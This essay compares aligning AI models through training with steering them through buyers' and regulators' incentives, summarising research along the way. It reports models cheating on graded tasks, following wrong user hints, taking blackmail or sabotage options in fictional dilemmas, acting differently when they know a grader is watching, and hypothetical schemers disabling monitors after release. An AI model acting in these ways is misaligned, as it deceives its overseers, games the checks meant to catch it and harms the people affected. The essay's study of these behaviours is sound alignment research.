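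A similar experiment could test whether buyers still control their agents. A company could tell half of its purchasing agents, chosen at random, to prefer candid assistants, and give the rest no such instruction. If both halves bought the same assistants, the company's preference would have had no effect. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether the effect was fading.

People also have less influence if they can't reverse a decision to use an AI system. A firm could test this by regularly having its staff choose suppliers for a week without AI. If the staff could no longer do it, the firm would have trouble dropping its AI purchasing agent even if it discovered that the agent was choosing badly.

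## How selection compares with training a model directly

Even if people lose influence over which AI systems spread, developers can still change the systems they make. A company whose assistant flatters people can retrain it without waiting for customers to leave. But training is only partly an alternative to selection, because much of modern training works by selection too.

### Training as a form of selection

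Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more likely if a grader scores them highly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the possible answers as a population. If ω is the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability, and s measures some trait of the answer, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

This is the Price equation again, with an average growth factor of 1. For traits that show in the text, the second term, which measures change during transmission, is zero, because an answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model writes it. Retraining counts as transmission when we compare one release with the next, but within the training run it is selection among answers.

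A trait can therefore spread in training even if nobody rewards it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and flattering, 20% correct and candid, 10% wrong and flattering, and 40% wrong and candid. The grader scores only correctness, and one update makes every correct answer 20% more likely and every wrong one 20% less likely. Flattery rises from 40% to 44%. If training continues this way until all answers are correct, flattery reaches 60%.

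Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and produced it in a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, trusting the user was a good way to get the answer right, and the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. Estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the growth of this habit.

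Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing it afterwards. It predicts that, for fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

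A simplified version of the equation above shows why this could happen. If an update raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward, R, exceeds the average, then

ΔT = η Cov(R, s)

where η is the size of the update. If developers spread training evenly over n kinds of task, and compare answers only within each kind, the change is η times the average of n covariances. A trick that pays in just one kind of task contributes a single covariance divided by n. A strategy that pays everywhere contributes all n of them.

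Differences in how often habits are rewarded compound over training. Suppose training lasts 1,200 rounds, and each round that rewards a habit multiplies its weight by 1.01. One habit is a trick that works on a single kind of task. The other is working out what the grader rewards, which works on every task but starts out 1,000 times rarer. If there is only one kind of task, both habits grow equally and the second stays 1,000 times rarer. If there are four equally common kinds, the trick is rewarded in only 300 rounds, and the second habit ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick.

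In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety could also make reward-seeking dominate, even when it started out rarer. According to a comment on the post, this happens only if strengthening a habit in one environment also strengthens it in others. The commenter also suggests that reasoning about reward might spread because a model can get better at it quickly, even if it works badly at first.

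### Why motives matter if behaviour is the same

Training selects behaviour, but several motives can produce the same behaviour. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed, starts from the patterns inside an AI model that drive its actions, and asks which of them would act during training in ways that keep them influential after release. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three prominent answers:

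- Fitness-seekers want influence after release for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as agreeing with the user or writing code that only satisfies the tests.

During training, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all cheat on a task whenever cheating raised the score. After release, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would probably keep writing code that only satisfies the tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking and other fitness-seeking goals are plausible because they are simple and require no unnecessary reasoning.

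The follow-up acknowledges that the model omits the AI's own reflection, which may be the main source of its motives. It also predicts that motives will keep changing after release, through something like cultural evolution, once AI systems have better memories and communicate more with one another. If so, training would set only the starting point for the kind of selection among agents that Chassang simulated.

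Researchers can test for one of these motives. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that its grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred the ordinary way. The other copy read the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used the compact style:

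gap = rate(grader for, leadership against) − rate(grader against, leadership for)

If the first copy used the compact style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the leadership would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to widen over the training run. When the articles set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small. The measure also detected a known difference between two models. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that researchers had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

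Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job. This made little difference to the early version.

It's unclear how general this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

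A model that cheats for reward may still behave well elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, often inventively, but was no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape. But when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it would do things it otherwise refused to do.

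This matters for indirect steering because buyers and regulators also grade models. If a model behaves well because it expects to be scored, a stricter purchasing test will improve its behaviour on the test but perhaps not elsewhere.

### What training can do that outside incentives cannot

Incentives select among existing systems, usually in response to what those systems have already done. Training can create a disposition that no existing system has, and that disposition can then prevent harm. Heylighen calls an animal's dislike of bitter berries a "vicarious selector" because it stands in for natural selection and acts before the animal comes to harm. A trained aversion to blackmail would similarly act before a model blackmailed anyone, whereas customers can leave the model only after they learn of the blackmail.

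In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training such an aversion. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases. The table shows the results of different kinds of further training and the amount of text used, measured in tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

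| Further training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little. Explaining the reasons for that behaviour made most of the difference. The most efficient training text did not resemble the test. It consisted of conversations in which a person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution before training on these conversations. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

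Training on the advice also generalized better to new situations. Training on near copies of the test raised the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, where the model trained on the advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same weakness. It had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

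In a further experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, which matters because that stage can strengthen whatever traits a model starts with. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer process.

Variety helped here too, as the model improved faster on the dilemmas when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded software tools and more complicated instructions to their safety exercises. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction about varied training therefore applies to good habits as well as bad ones. Variety favours general habits over tricks that work only in particular exercises, but whether the model learns decency or learns to please the grader depends on what the exercises reward.

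Work on other models supports teaching models the reasons for their values. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Chloe Li and colleagues had open models read documents explaining their intended values before seeing any examples of good behaviour. In similar tests, harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% for one Qwen model and from 68% to 5% for another. An OpenAI method reduced them less, to 14% and 48%.

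Li and colleagues also trained two identical models to have the same cheese preferences. One had first been trained on text saying that these preferences reflected pro-American values, the other on text saying that they reflected a concern for affordability. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. A buyer who saw only their cheese choices could not have told the two models apart.

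The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small share of exercises in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Harmful fine-tuning also eroded the traits less. If that holds for openly published models, trained values could survive better in the versions that other people derive from them.

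### How far to trust the training

Kutasov and colleagues also found that good behaviour can depend on whether the model is playing the character of Claude. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

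Training sometimes carries over well and sometimes doesn't, and developers often learn which only by trying. There is not yet a principled account of what goals agents trained on a sequence of tasks will pursue in unfamiliar environments, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 such sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

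Good results on the dilemmas also don't prove that a model is safe. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful option in these tests, but acknowledge that their audits can't rule out that it would take catastrophic action on its own in some situations. They wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic.

If people are safe partly because models have limited ability, that protection will shrink as models improve, and training will have to replace it. Nobody has yet shown that training can do this. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

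### What incentives can do that training cannot

Good training methods only help models whose developers use them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested how often AI agents cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google DeepMind model, cheated 62.8% of the time, and that Grok 4.7, made by SpaceXAI, did so 50.9% of the time. The rate was only 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

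Customers can't retrain Grok, but they can refuse to buy it, and a public ranking makes that easier. Regulators and insurers can also put pressure on a developer that has no interest in alignment. This pressure works even if the developer doesn't believe the problem is real, as long as it needs customers or access to a market.

Incentives also help determine which training methods survive. Anthropic relies heavily on explaining its constitution to the model, while OpenAI's experiment rewarded measurable traits. The Decoder notes that no direct comparison of the two approaches exists. If one company's models sell better, rivals have a reason to copy its methods. Buyers could therefore determine which approach to alignment prevails without knowing it, and perhaps for reasons unrelated to either approach.

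A badly chosen rule can favour worse training methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an industry-wide speed limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can produce score-chasing. The limit could also stop a less capable model before a more capable one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 scored much higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137).

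Even with a good test, a buyer has to accept or reject all of a system's traits together, while a developer can at least try to change one and keep the rest. In another of Gray Swan's tests, hidden malicious instructions misled Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the best result of any model. A firm that dropped all of Google's models because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats would also lose Argon's resistance to these attacks.

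### The two methods side by side

| | Direct alignment | Indirect steering |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Can aim at one disposition, but others may change with it | Accepts or rejects a system with all its traits |
| Speed | Can change the next version of a model | Slow, unless developers retrain in response |
| Reach | Models whose developers choose to do it, and versions derived from them | Any developer that needs customers, funding or market access |
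| Cost | Modest per model, once someone has found a method that works | Continues for as long as the pressure has to last |
| Checkability | Requires access to the developer's records and models | Rules are public, but their effect on values is hard to see |

Selection among finished systems is slow. In Lo and Zhao's comparison, it took 145 generations to do what learning did in 22. But incentives can change systems before the unsuccessful ones dwindle. If a large customer announces that it will stop buying assistants that cheat, developers may retrain theirs before the deadline, and the change then takes only as long as the retraining.

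The successful advice in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment came to only about 3 million tokens, perhaps as much text as 25 novels. Finding it took many failed attempts with other text, but a rival can now copy the approach without repeating them. Incentives, by contrast, need continued effort, because someone has to design new tests as models learn to pass the old ones. Buyers may also have to do without a cheaper or more capable product.

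Outsiders can't easily check what training has done. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that the company could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

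Within weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of treating "part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the arrangement, that the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that they could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

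Incentives are harder to check than they look. Anyone can read a law or a purchasing rule and see which products gain customers, but a product's success doesn't show whether the rule improved its values or only its scores. Kaplan reported that automated tests found less misalignment in Anthropic's larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan also warned that such figures are becoming harder to interpret as models grow more aware of being tested. A buyer who relied on these scores would have the same difficulty interpreting them as the company that produced them.

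### How training and selection combine

Training produces variants of AI systems, and selection helps determine which of them last. Neither is enough if the other works against it. For example, a developer that trains its assistant to be candid may lose market share to one that doesn't.

A simple calculation shows how the two forces balance. Suppose aligned systems grow more slowly than their rivals by a fraction c in each cycle, and developers then retrain a fraction t of the unaligned systems so that they become aligned. If successors keep their predecessors' values, the aligned share settles at

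t/c

or at 100% if t is at least as large as c. With a disadvantage of 5% and retraining that reaches 2% of unaligned systems per cycle, 40% of systems end up aligned. If retraining stops, competition wears that share away.

Developers could raise the share of aligned systems to 80% by doubling the retraining to 4%. A purchasing rule that halved aligned systems' disadvantage to 2.5% would have the same effect without extra retraining. If the rule removed the disadvantage entirely, even a little retraining would eventually align every system, and if it made alignment an advantage, aligned systems would spread without retraining.

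This calculation treats the cost of a trained value as fixed, but better training can lower it. A model that refuses many harmless requests along with harmful ones will lose customers. A model that understands why it should refuse harmful requests may turn down fewer harmless ones, so a purchasing rule would have less lost business to offset. Incentives can also pay for the research that makes such training possible.

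The calculation also assumes that people can tell which systems are aligned. If a purchasing rule rewards good test scores, developers can meet it by training on near copies of the test, as Kutasov and colleagues did in their less successful experiments. The rule then rewards shallow training as much as deep training, and shallow training is easier to design.

### Where to put the effort

The best argument for working on training is that it can produce models worth selecting. A few developers make the most capable models, so a better method can reach millions of people in a single release, without a new law or a change in customers' tastes. The methods Kutasov and colleagues describe needed little data and improved behaviour in situations unlike the training text. If models come to behave well for the right reasons, the limits of buyers' and regulators' tests matter less.

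The argument for working on incentives is that better training methods make little difference if skipping them is more profitable. Some developers ignore these methods. The rates of cheating in Gray Swan's ranking differ by a factor of almost 80, and research at the best company will not by itself improve the worst. Even a careful developer faces pressure from rivals when deciding how much to spend on alignment, and dropped commitments show that its priorities can change.

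At present, an extra researcher at a developer willing to work on alignment can probably improve that company's models faster than an extra law can. Laws become relatively more useful if the leading developers stop being willing to do this work, or if capable models become cheap enough for many developers to build, because nobody can then align them one company at a time.

If outside evaluators had access to training runs, developers would have more reason to fix bad rewards, knowing that evaluators would examine them. Customers could also begin to distinguish a model with better values from one that had only learned to pass the test. Governments and large buyers could make such access a condition of doing business, so that the market would select for how companies train their models.
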